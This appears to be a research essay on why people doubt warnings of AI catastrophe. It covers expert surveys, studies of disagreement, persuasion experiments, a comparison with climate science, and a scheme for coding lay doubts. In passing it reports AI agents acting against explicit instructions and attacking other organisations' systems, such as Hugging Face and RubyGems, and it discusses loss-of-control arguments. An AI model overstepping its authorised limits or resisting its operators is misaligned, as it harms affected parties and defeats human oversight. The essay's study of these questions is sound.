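The experts who worried least also knew least about safety research. Almost two thirds of the experts had either never heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument for loss of control, or knew only the name. Field attributed the lack of worry to ignorance of the research, but the lack of worry could also have caused the ignorance.

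Many safety researchers chose the job out of concern, which makes them the clearest case of worry coming first. On a five-point scale, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics, so even a few of them could account for part of the link between worry and familiarity. Something similar happens in philosophy. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. The likelier explanation seems to be that believers are more drawn to the subject, though the other philosophers may be missing a good argument.

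Field's data also show that the most worried experts knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. Someone could argue from this that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work, but that argument would be just as weak as the one that doubters are skeptical because they are ignorant.

The AI Impacts result is some evidence against ignorance as the explanation, since researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as the other respondents. But researchers can have thought about smarter-than-human machines without knowing the argument for loss of control, so the two surveys may have measured different things.

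Lay doubt raises the same problem. Field's survey can't separate the two explanations even for people who work in AI. Separating them would take an experiment in which people encounter the argument for the first time.

### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find exactly where public figures disagree about AI. They used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and sort these into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

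The interviews contained 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. When the models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for human relationships. But the two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts.

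The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Koçak and colleagues found that both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures appearing along the way, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a fault for a century or more, and that a fatal mistake would leave no second chance. A lay person could learn every current fact the two men agree on and still side with either of them.

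The study is limited because one podcast host chose the speakers and the models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76% of conclusions. But it gets some support from an earlier project that Koçak and colleagues cite, in which small groups of opposed experts held discussions for months and moved little closer to agreement. Those experts also disagreed more about forecasts and causes than about morals.

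Experts are divided even on much narrower forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize maths problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. In 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems.

Experts can also disagree about the present if the question depends on a label. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Although Cybernews had supplied a definition of AGI, 22% said it already exists. Another 4% thought AGI impossible, but just over half thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five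 years, and 8% found it not at all plausible.

### Can anyone test a 10% chance of extinction?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, rejects the percentages altogether. She told The Guardian, in an article that the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets summarised, that such claims are unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute them. A source familiar with Anthropic's thinking conceded in the same article that the exact odds are probably unknown.

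For a single figure she is right, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, roughly as Evan Hubinger did, and a doubter gives 0.1%. If humanity is still here in ten years, the first forecaster had expected that with a probability of 90% and the doubter with a probability of 99.9%. A listener who began by trusting the two equally should now put the chance that the doubter was right at

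0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.9) ≈ 53%.

Ten years of waiting would barely have helped us tell which forecasts were more accurate. We can check ordinary forecasts, such as the chance of rain, by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days with a 10% forecast. We can't check extinction forecasts this way because there are no repeated outcomes to compare them with.

But the objection applies as much to LeCun's figure as to Hubinger's, so anyone who thinks the estimates are worthless can't use that as a reason for confidence that nothing will happen. AI Impacts makes a related point in reply to people who call its results guesses. It accepts that the figures are probably unreliable, but argues that governments are already acting on a guess about the future, whether they regulate AI or decline to. It adds that the results disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

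Some of the vagueness comes from carelessly worded questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction as no human being remaining alive, so a disaster that killed billions would not qualify. It also argues that a probability of extinction tells us little without a time period and the assumptions behind it. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent loss of power, and its general version sets no deadline. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

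Experts disagree even when the question is better worded. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known for any estimate. So a lay person who says nobody can know the odds agrees with some specialists.

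Claims about events leading up to catastrophe are easier to check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines what will count for its questions. Its experts gave a 25% chance that a government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2028. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released them. Dario Amodei warned in September that a swarm of bots might take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, so it will be clear by the end of September 2027 whether this happened.

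### Which experts?

Amodei's warning also shows why it matters which experts a journalist calls. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus told The Guardian that the idea of the whole internet being vulnerable was absurd. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, explained that such attacks tend to fail because the internet isn't uniform and traffic reroutes around damage. Amodei, who runs an AI company, may know better than either of them what the next model will do, but his forecast also depends on how networks break, which is Woodward's subject.

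Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She told Prospect that industry insiders are believed uncritically whether they praise AI or fear it, while critics are put in the "sceptics box". The headline of Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) advertised nine AI experts who warn that AI could kill us all, and the article was about people working at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Such people can be well informed and still be a poor sample of expert opinion. Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff, one of whom, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits it found them through its own contacts and that those who agreed to be interviewed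 were mainly people with something to say.

Bender is right that the news overrepresents insiders, but a wider choice of experts would not always favour the doubters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. On some other questions, outside experts do support lay doubt. Geoffrey Hinton suspects that today's AI systems have some awareness, but Prospect reports that very few cognitive scientists agree. A lay person who doubts that a chatbot is conscious is therefore closer to most of those scientists than Hinton is.

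### How far the comparison with climate science goes

People who want to correct AI doubters often have climate change in mind. Field writes that scepticism about climate science has delayed action and that scepticism about AI safety could likewise be catastrophic, but also warns against undue alarm. The comparison suggests that mistaken doubt will delay action that people need if the danger is real, but it is not evidence that the danger is real.

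Climate scientists came to agree because they had things to measure. Charles Keeling began recording carbon dioxide on Hawaii's Mauna Loa in 1958, when the air held about 315 parts per million, and it now holds more than 420. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, as physicists expect from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues reviewed nearly 12,000 climate paper abstracts. Of those that took a position on the cause of recent warming, 97% attributed it to people.

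No instrument measures how close AI is to escaping control. Tests of AI systems and reports of incidents are the nearest equivalent, and experts interpret the same incident in opposite ways. Climate scientists still disagree about some important quantities, such as how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C, so the top is less than twice the bottom. The middle half of the AI researchers' risk estimates runs from 1% to 25%. These are different kinds of range, but the difference in width gives an idea of how much less evidence AI researchers have.

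In both climate science and AI safety, the closest specialists are the most convinced. Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman reported in 2009 that 82% of the Earth scientists they surveyed thought human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures, as did 75 of the 77 most specialised climate researchers. An AI doubter could reply that safety researchers, unlike most climatologists, often enter their field already afraid of the danger they study, and that they have no equivalent of temperature records to show whether they are wrong.

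The comparison with climate skepticism is weakest on the origin of the doubt. Oil companies and their allies paid to make climate science look less settled than it was. A group convened by the American Petroleum Institute wrote in a 1998 plan that it would achieve victory when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. By then, Exxon's own scientists had been predicting the warming accurately for years. No comparable campaign to deny AI catastrophe has come to light. AI investors have paid to fight regulation, notably through Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million, but opposing regulation is different from concealing scientific findings. The leading AI companies also publicise the danger themselves, which Exxon did not do. People who doubt AI catastrophe are therefore less likely than climate doubters to be repeating a message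 that the industry paid for.

### What experts agree on

An expert belief can show that a lay belief is wrong if researchers who disagree about catastrophe share the expert belief, or if anyone can check it against a public record. The lay beliefs in this table are invented, like the remarks in the earlier table.

| Lay belief | What experts think, or what the record shows | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|
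| "Only people selling AI worry about this." | Half of 1,489 researchers across the field gave at least a 10% chance | Yes |
| "The experts all say AI will probably kill us." | About three quarters gave less than 25% | Yes |
| "A program can only do what it's told." | OpenAI's agents went online against explicit instructions | Yes |
| "Nobody could do serious harm with AI." | Malicious use was the commonest worry in the UCL survey | Yes |
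| "Machines will never match people." | 4% of the Cybernews researchers thought AGI impossible | Probably, but the sample is small |
| "We can always switch it off." | 35% of Field's experts agreed | Not settled |
| "It's a long way off." | The median date is 2042 or 2098, depending on the question | Not settled |
| "It's very unlikely." | About a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less | No |

A survey can show what researchers believe, but not whether they are right. It can therefore show that a person who says only salesmen worry about AI is wrong, whatever happens with AI. The belief that a program does only what it's told is also wrong about current systems, and LeCun and Yampolskiy would correct it equally readily, though they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. A doubter can accept both corrections without having to conclude that catastrophe is likely.

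Experts agree more about remedies than about the odds of catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety, but they divided almost evenly over whether AI should advance faster, more slowly or at its present speed. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to make the chance far smaller. A lay person can reject that advice without making a factual error, because the advice depends on how much progress we would give up for safety.

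Some AI researchers reach much the same conclusion as lay doubters. About 22% of Americans in the Public First poll saw a very small risk or no risk that AI would destroy humanity, and about 25% of the AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less. The questions differ, so the similar percentages may be partly coincidence. But anyone who calls the lay doubters mistaken and the researchers sceptical needs to base that distinction on their reasons.

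## Do doubters change their minds when given the arguments?

People who hear the case for AI catastrophe often become a little more worried, at least right afterwards. Nobody appears to have shown that the worry lasts, or to have properly tested whether it depends on who makes the case.

Experiments of this kind could show why people doubt. If people doubt because they lack information, as the deficit model assumes, the arguments should reduce their doubt whoever presents them. If they doubt because they distrust the people giving the warning, the same words should persuade them more when they come from someone they trust. These explanations overlap, because a listener can check the logic of the argument for loss of control but has to take some of its premises on trust, such as the claim that training can leave a system with goals nobody chose. A distrustful person might therefore reject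 even a clear explanation.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

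Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one.

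| What people had heard before | Number of people | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People with the least prior exposure raised their estimates most, as the information account predicts. But if missing information had been holding their estimates down, they should have started lower than everyone else, and they started at about the same level. After the talk, they tended to give higher estimates than people with more exposure, whereas teaching usually brings beginners closer to the well informed. They may have picked up the case for catastrophe without the replies that the others already knew. However, the survey asked about prior exposure only at the end,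 so some people may have reported little exposure just because they had realised how little they had known.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question again in a room where the speaker had just argued for one answer. The speaker was also one of the two people who ran the survey. And the audience contained few typical doubters. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. About 43% of the audience started with an estimate below 40%, and they were about as likely to change their estimates as the rest. But someone who thinks the danger is small and still attends a talk by Soares is probably more open to persuasion than most doubters.

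### Headlines, readings and slogans

Random assignment provides the missing comparison group. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the headline experiments described earlier, where a control group saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in style. On a five-point scale, readers rated AI's capacity to cause catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

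These readers may have changed their minds simply because they inferred that a subject in the news deserves some worry. A headline contains hardly any argument, so a better understanding of the danger was probably not the reason.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, each read one of four short pieces. One summarised expert opinion, one explained instrumental convergence, one used an analogy to explain superintelligence, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said the piece had made them more concerned. Wilson had no control group, and asking people how a text changed their views encourages them to say that it did.

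Wilson believes that skepticism comes from "a lack of understanding of what the risks are". His results do not particularly support this. The story raised concern most and the explanation of instrumental convergence raised it least, although the differences could be due to chance. If people mainly lacked an explanation of why a machine might resist its owners, one would expect that explanation to raise more concern.

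AI experts changed their views even less. Field randomly gave each expert one of four texts: a piece by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies; or, as a baseline, a Wired article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Field concludes that the experts held settled worldviews, which may be true, but only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text. With so few people, the study had almost no chance of detecting an effect as small as the one from the headlines.

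In written comments, one expert accused the text of extrapolating "naively" from a set of data points, and another complained that it contained no evidence. People who object to a particular step in an argument have usually understood that step, so explaining it again is unlikely to persuade them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, conclude that extinction is a poor subject for public campaigns. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages each, drawn from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Of the six themes, jobs and children did best. Existential risk did worst overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

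The method measures how messages compare with one another as calls to action, not what people believe or whether a message changed their beliefs. A mother may find a message about children more compelling than one about extinction whether she thinks extinction is quite likely or absurd. Because the scores are relative, the lowest-scoring message may still have an effect, and the highest-scoring one may not get anyone to sign a petition.

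Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people resist talk of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to compare it with. Avoiding thoughts of death is neither ignorance nor distrust, so some people might doubt for a reason that neither account covers. The message test did not examine these explanations, and it took place before the hacking incidents of 2026, which gave campaigners something more concrete to describe.

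### Does it matter who is speaking?

A randomised experiment has tested whether the messenger matters, but its topic was AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text, from either a scientist or a journalist, that either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using too much. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

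The positive texts raised the rating by about 20 points and the negative ones lowered it by about 29. The choice of messenger changed these figures by at most two points. Among the many other outcomes, the messenger affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

This is only weak evidence against the distrust account, because neither a scientist nor a journalist has an obvious product to sell by describing AI's energy use. People who call AI companies' warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch are objecting to a speaker who profits, so a fair test would have to include such a speaker.

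*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes focus groups in which people register their reactions while they listen to a script. The first script argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had given warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and participants no longer found the danger implausible.

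Supporters of either account could claim this result, because the new script both supplied a missing fact and removed three executives whom listeners might distrust. It also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and there is no way to tell which change made the difference. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and focus groups are too small to give reliable figures. The story may also be less persuasive outside a focus group. After the attack became public, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied.

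When Jacob Coxon spoke about the risk, he had resigned and no longer worked for an AI company. Fortune (2026) judged that politicians of both parties responded to him as they had not to four earlier alarms. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". But Coxon's resignation may not fully explain the response, because he spoke after a summer of hacking incidents and several Anthropic researchers publicly backed him.

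Coxon's departure from the company did not win over everyone who distrusted it. The Daily Wire dismissed him as an entry-level employee. A doubter who rejects warnings from executives because they profit, and from a former employee because he was junior, may have rejected the message first and then looked for a fault in the speaker. To find out whether the distrust came first, researchers have to ask people whom they trust before showing them any warning.

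### Do the changes last?

The Harvard survey and the studies by Hoes and Gilardi, Wilson and Field all recorded people's opinions immediately after exposure. Research on persuasion in general suggests most of the effect would fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after they talked with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI conversations had shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 remained. Human persuaders had shifted them by 7.3 points, and the 0.4 that remained was indistinguishable from zero. If the Harvard shift of 6.4 points faded in the same proportion as the human persuaders' effect, about a third of a point would be left.

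Some changes of mind last longer. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) reanalysed two of their experiments and found that, among people with average trust in AI, the conversations reduced belief by about 17 points in one and 13 in the other, compared with a control group. This is good evidence that information can change the minds of people who distrust official accounts.

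But conspiracy theories often make claims that existing evidence contradicts, such as claims about how hot a fire must be to weaken steel, and a persuader can supply that evidence. Someone arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe can correct false beliefs about what current systems have done, but has no comparable evidence about what future systems will do.

### Why being persuaded is not the same as having been wrong

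Even a large and lasting shift would not prove that the doubt was mistaken. Brodeur and colleagues used different texts to move some people towards thinking AI is good for the environment and others towards thinking it is bad. Each text may have been accurate about the part of the subject it covered, but the two groups can't both have moved closer to the truth about AI's overall effect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found that people's beliefs also shift during conversations with manipulative chatbots. A shift is evidence of an earlier error only if the method that produced it moves people towards true beliefs more reliably than towards false ones.

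At Harvard, the newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the higher estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people updated their beliefs. But one would equally expect both changes when a good speaker addresses people new to the subject. Although Kestin put objections to Soares, nobody argued the other side at length. If an equally skilled speaker had spent the hour explaining why extinction is very unlikely, the same newcomers might have lowered their estimates and become just as confident.

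*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. The objection has some force. Engagious dropped the executives' warnings because they had failed with conservatives, not because they were false. The Hugging Face story that replaced them is true, and people who hadn't heard it did learn something. But the evidence that it is true comes from the investigation of the attack, and its success with focus groups is no further evidence.

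The same caution applies to people who do not change their minds. The experts who kept their opinions after reading Russell may have had a good reply to him, or they may have skimmed the text and not cared.

### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

The evidence slightly favours the information account, because randomised experiments have shown that content can change people's views a little, while the distrust account has only suggestive support from focus groups. But nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment in which different people give the same warning of AI catastrophe, so the distrust account remains largely untested.

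An experiment on whether the arguments change doubters' minds should recruit people who think the risk of AI catastrophe is very small or zero, and first ask how much they trust AI companies and what they know of the arguments. Researchers would then randomly give participants either a bare warning or the full argument, from an AI company executive, a former AI company employee, or an academic with no stake in the industry. Another group would read something unrelated, and a last group would read an equally well-written case against expecting catastrophe.

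The 2023 statement would work well as a warning without supporting arguments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the academic Yoshua Bengio, so researchers could truthfully attribute the same sentence to a company head or an academic. They could also tell some readers what the speaker stands to gain. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers a model, since in one of its studies some participants learned about the persuader's motives before the conversation began.

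| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The full argument reduces doubt by about the same amount whoever gives it, and the bare warning does little | People lacked information |
| The academic persuades more than the executive, mainly among people who already distrusted AI companies | People distrusted the source |
| Nothing reduces doubt, whoever is speaking | People disagree for reasons of their own, or avoid the subject |
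| The case against catastrophe moves people just as far the other way | The shifts reflect skilled presentation more than the strength of the evidence |

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that people's estimates on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. To compare an executive with an academic, they need

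2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5² ≈ 392

people in each group, or about 784 altogether. But they also want to know whether the full argument adds more to the bare warning when the academic gives it than when the executive does. That means comparing two differences across four groups, which takes four times as many people to detect a gap of the same size, or about 3,100. Adding the former employee and the other groups would raise the total further, as would contacting everyone again six months later, because many would not reply. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had 4,800 participants, so a study of this size is feasible.

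## How can a study tell a reasonable doubt from an error?

A study can tell a reasonable doubt from an error by splitting each doubt into a reason and a conclusion, then marking as wrong only reasons that evidence contradicts and conclusions that don't follow from their reasons. This is a proposal, as nobody appears to have coded doubts about AI catastrophe this way. An experiment that varies the messenger could show what persuades doubters, but not whether they were mistaken to begin with.

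The closest thing to it is a 2023 survey in which researchers asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports how two coders sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed, with some comments falling under several themes. About 36% thought other problems mattered more, 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet. Another 8.8% expected people to stay in control, and 5% thought AI incapable of harm, usually because it has no feelings or consciousness.

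None of the themes concerns the honesty of the people giving the warning. The wording of the question may explain this, since the statement invites people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Suspicion about their honesty may also have spread later, as company executives repeated their warnings.

Grouping responses by theme doesn't show which ones are errors, so a coder has to look at each claim. Under "control", one person wrote that AI "will only do as programed", which is false of current systems. Another thought there would be no problem "as long as AI is handled correctly from the get-go", and many worried researchers would agree. Under "not yet", one person put the danger more than a century away, while another complained that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably.

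### Six questions to ask about a doubt

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer, "They only say it to sell it, so there's nothing in it." The interviewer and the coder would need answers to six questions.

| Question | Answer in this invented interview |
|---|---|
| What exactly does the statement deny? | That the warners are sincere, and also that there is any danger |
| What evidence has the speaker met? | News clips of company executives, but nothing from independent scientists |
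| Do experts agree on the point? | Many outside the companies see a danger, but they disagree about its size |
| Does she doubt reassuring claims from the same companies? | Yes. She laughs at a company's claim that its chatbot is safe |
| What would change her mind? | The same warning from somebody who gains nothing by it |
| When did she say it? | In May 2026, before the summer's hacking incidents |

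The coder would record her distrust of the companies as defensible and her inference from it that there is no danger as faulty. A leaflet about machine learning would address neither. An interview with Yoshua Bengio, who has no AI company to promote, would come much closer to what she asked for.

An interviewer may have to ask people what their statements deny. The Rethink Priorities coders counted only explicit content, so they did not treat "AI is nothing to worry about" as a denial that AI could cause extinction. That rule is sound, because a coder who infers the missing conclusion may record that inference as the speaker's mistake. But it leaves many statements unclear, and a follow-up question such as "Do you mean there's no risk at all?" would clarify them.

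A study needs to define "catastrophe" with the same care. One respondent called the extinction risk overblown and feared that governments would use AI against their own people. Under a definition as broad as the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, this person could reject the extinction risk and still expect a catastrophe. Most of the 36% who put other problems first had not denied any fact about AI. Someone who wants governments to spend the money on climate change, for example, is ranking dangers.

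What people have seen of AI is a better guide to whether their doubts are reasonable than how expert they feel. A survey of Americans by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored well on its knowledge questions were more ready to acknowledge the risks of advanced AI. But frequent users, self-described experts and technology workers held views much like those of the low scorers. The group's quiz may favour knowledge that makes people worry. Still, people can clearly use AI without understanding it. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, reports that only 28% of them, and 27% of regular users, knew that a chatbot generates its answer by guessing which words should come next.

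The interviewer should therefore ask which systems the speaker has used, for what, and where they heard about the danger. From the answers, the researcher can tell whether the speaker was in a position to know what they claimed, though not whether the claim is true. The Cumbrian farmers, for example, were in a position to know about valley grass but not about isotopes.

Experts have to agree on the particular claim, not on catastrophe as a whole. Under the earlier standard, a claim counts as established if researchers who disagree about catastrophe all accept it, or if a public record settles it. The Cumbrian case suggests that a coder should also ask whether anyone has tested the claim in the conditions the speaker is talking about. In June 1986 the government's scientists agreed that caesium would sink out of reach of the grass, but they had tested this on clay, not on peat like Cumbria's.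 With this added condition, a forecast about systems that nobody has built is not an established fact, however many experts share it.

People who discount a warning because the company profits should also discount that company's reassurances, for the reason given in the arithmetic on interested testimony. The interviewer can read out a real reassurance, such as OpenAI's description of its agents' attack on RubyGems as "benign", and ask what the speaker thinks of it. If someone accepts the reassurance but dismisses the warning as salesmanship, their doubt probably doesn't come from distrust of the company.

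Some people can say what would change their minds. One respondent in 2023 thought AI was more beneficial than harmful, but added, "If it becomes more harmful in the future, that answer would likely change." Events can test a doubt like that. Interviewers should ask people directly what would change their minds instead of presenting arguments and seeing whether they are persuaded, because people who aren't persuaded may have a good reply or may not have been listening.

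The date of a statement matters because AI changes quickly. In 2023, the complaint about Siri was fair evidence about the AI most people had on their phones. Someone who uses it in late 2026 to show what AI can do overlooks agents that broke into other companies' systems. A coder should record separately whether a statement was reasonable when the speaker made it and whether it is still true. Otherwise, a study published two years after its interviews may count statements as errors even though they were reasonable at the time.

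### From answers to codes

The answers lead to four codes, and a statement can receive more than one. A statement contains a factual error if experts on both sides reject part of it or a public record contradicts it. It contains a faulty inference if its conclusion doesn't follow from its reason, even if the reason is true. A claim that rests on a disputed forecast or a judgement about somebody's motives is an open question. A view about what deserves attention or money is a priority, which evidence can inform but can't refute.

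*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* quotes a definition of a mental model as "a mix of factual knowledge, erroneous assumptions, value judgements, and uncertainty". Only the erroneous assumptions are misconceptions. A gap analysis with no code for value judgements and uncertainty will tend to record them as mistakes.

### A hundred invented doubts

Suppose interviewers collect 100 statements of doubt. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the counting works, not to estimate how common each doubt is.

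| What the speaker says | Statements | Errors if coders count every conflict with the expert model | Errors if they count only checkable falsehoods | Errors if they count falsehoods and faulty inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies warn in order to sell | 30 | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Forecasters were wrong before | 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Chatbots fail at simple things | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Programmers write every step the AI takes | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
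| A computer cannot want anything | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 15 | 37 |

The expert model here affirms the risk, so every doubt about the risk conflicts with it, and coders who count conflicts find 100 errors.

Only the 15 statements about programmers can be checked and shown to be false. Developers shape a system through training, and experts accept this even when they disagree about catastrophe. The mistake is common in real life. *How do people think AI works?* reports a survey in which 33% thought that AI learns to write from rules that programmers wrote down.

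The ten people who say that a computer cannot want anything are harder to classify. Whether they are right depends partly on what "want" means, and many of the experts in Field's less worried camp would agree with them. A safety researcher would answer that a system needs only to keep acting towards an outcome when people try to stop it. The coder should record the claim as an open question and note that it bears on loss of control, not misuse.

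The 55 people who mention salesmanship or failed forecasts have evidence on their side. But suppose that 22 of them also conclude that there is no risk. That doesn't follow, because a worthless warning doesn't change the danger, and a run of failed forecasts can't rule out a small chance of disaster. Adding these 22 to the 15 gives 37. The other 33 say only that company statements or predicted dates are unreliable, which is defensible. The example also assumes that nobody infers from a clumsy chatbot that there is no risk. In a real study, the coders would have to look for that inference too, and the total would probably be higher.

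Each total leads to a different message. A team that finds 100 errors would write to everyone and probably explain how capable systems could lead to loss of control. The 30 people who suspect a sales pitch would receive more of what they already take to be one. The 20 who have watched a chatbot get a sum wrong would be told that they are mistaken about something they saw.

If the team counted 15 errors, it would write a short explanation of how developers train AI and test whether readers understood it. The explanation would be accurate and hard to object to, but it might not change anyone's view of catastrophe, since a person can understand training and still agree with the quarter of researchers who put the risk at 1% or less. It also wouldn't address the 22 people who drew a conclusion their reasons can't support.

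With 37, the team would add a message for those 22. In it, the team could acknowledge that AI companies profit from attention and that forecasters have missed many dates, but point out that neither fact measures the danger. The team could also name people who give the warning without gaining from it. The 33 with a defensible doubt don't need a correction. If anyone should change in response to them, it is the companies and forecasters, who could admit independent inspectors and attach dates and probabilities to their warnings.

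Another weakness of the count of conflicts is that it depends on which experts the researchers choose. If they had drawn their expert model from the sceptical quarter of the profession, the statements about programmers would still be wrong, but hardly any of the others would conflict with the model. The total would drop from 100 to about 15 even though the speakers had said the same things. The 15 and the 37 would stay the same, because a sceptical expert also knows how developers train AI and has no better reason to accept the step from "they profit" to "there is no risk".

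### Coding fear as well as doubt

A fair procedure also has to look for mistakes among people who fear AI catastrophe. Rethink Priorities formally coded only the comments of people who disagreed with the statement. That suited its aim of understanding opposition, and it notes that many who agreed simply repeated that AI was a risk. But this coding could not reveal errors among those who agreed.

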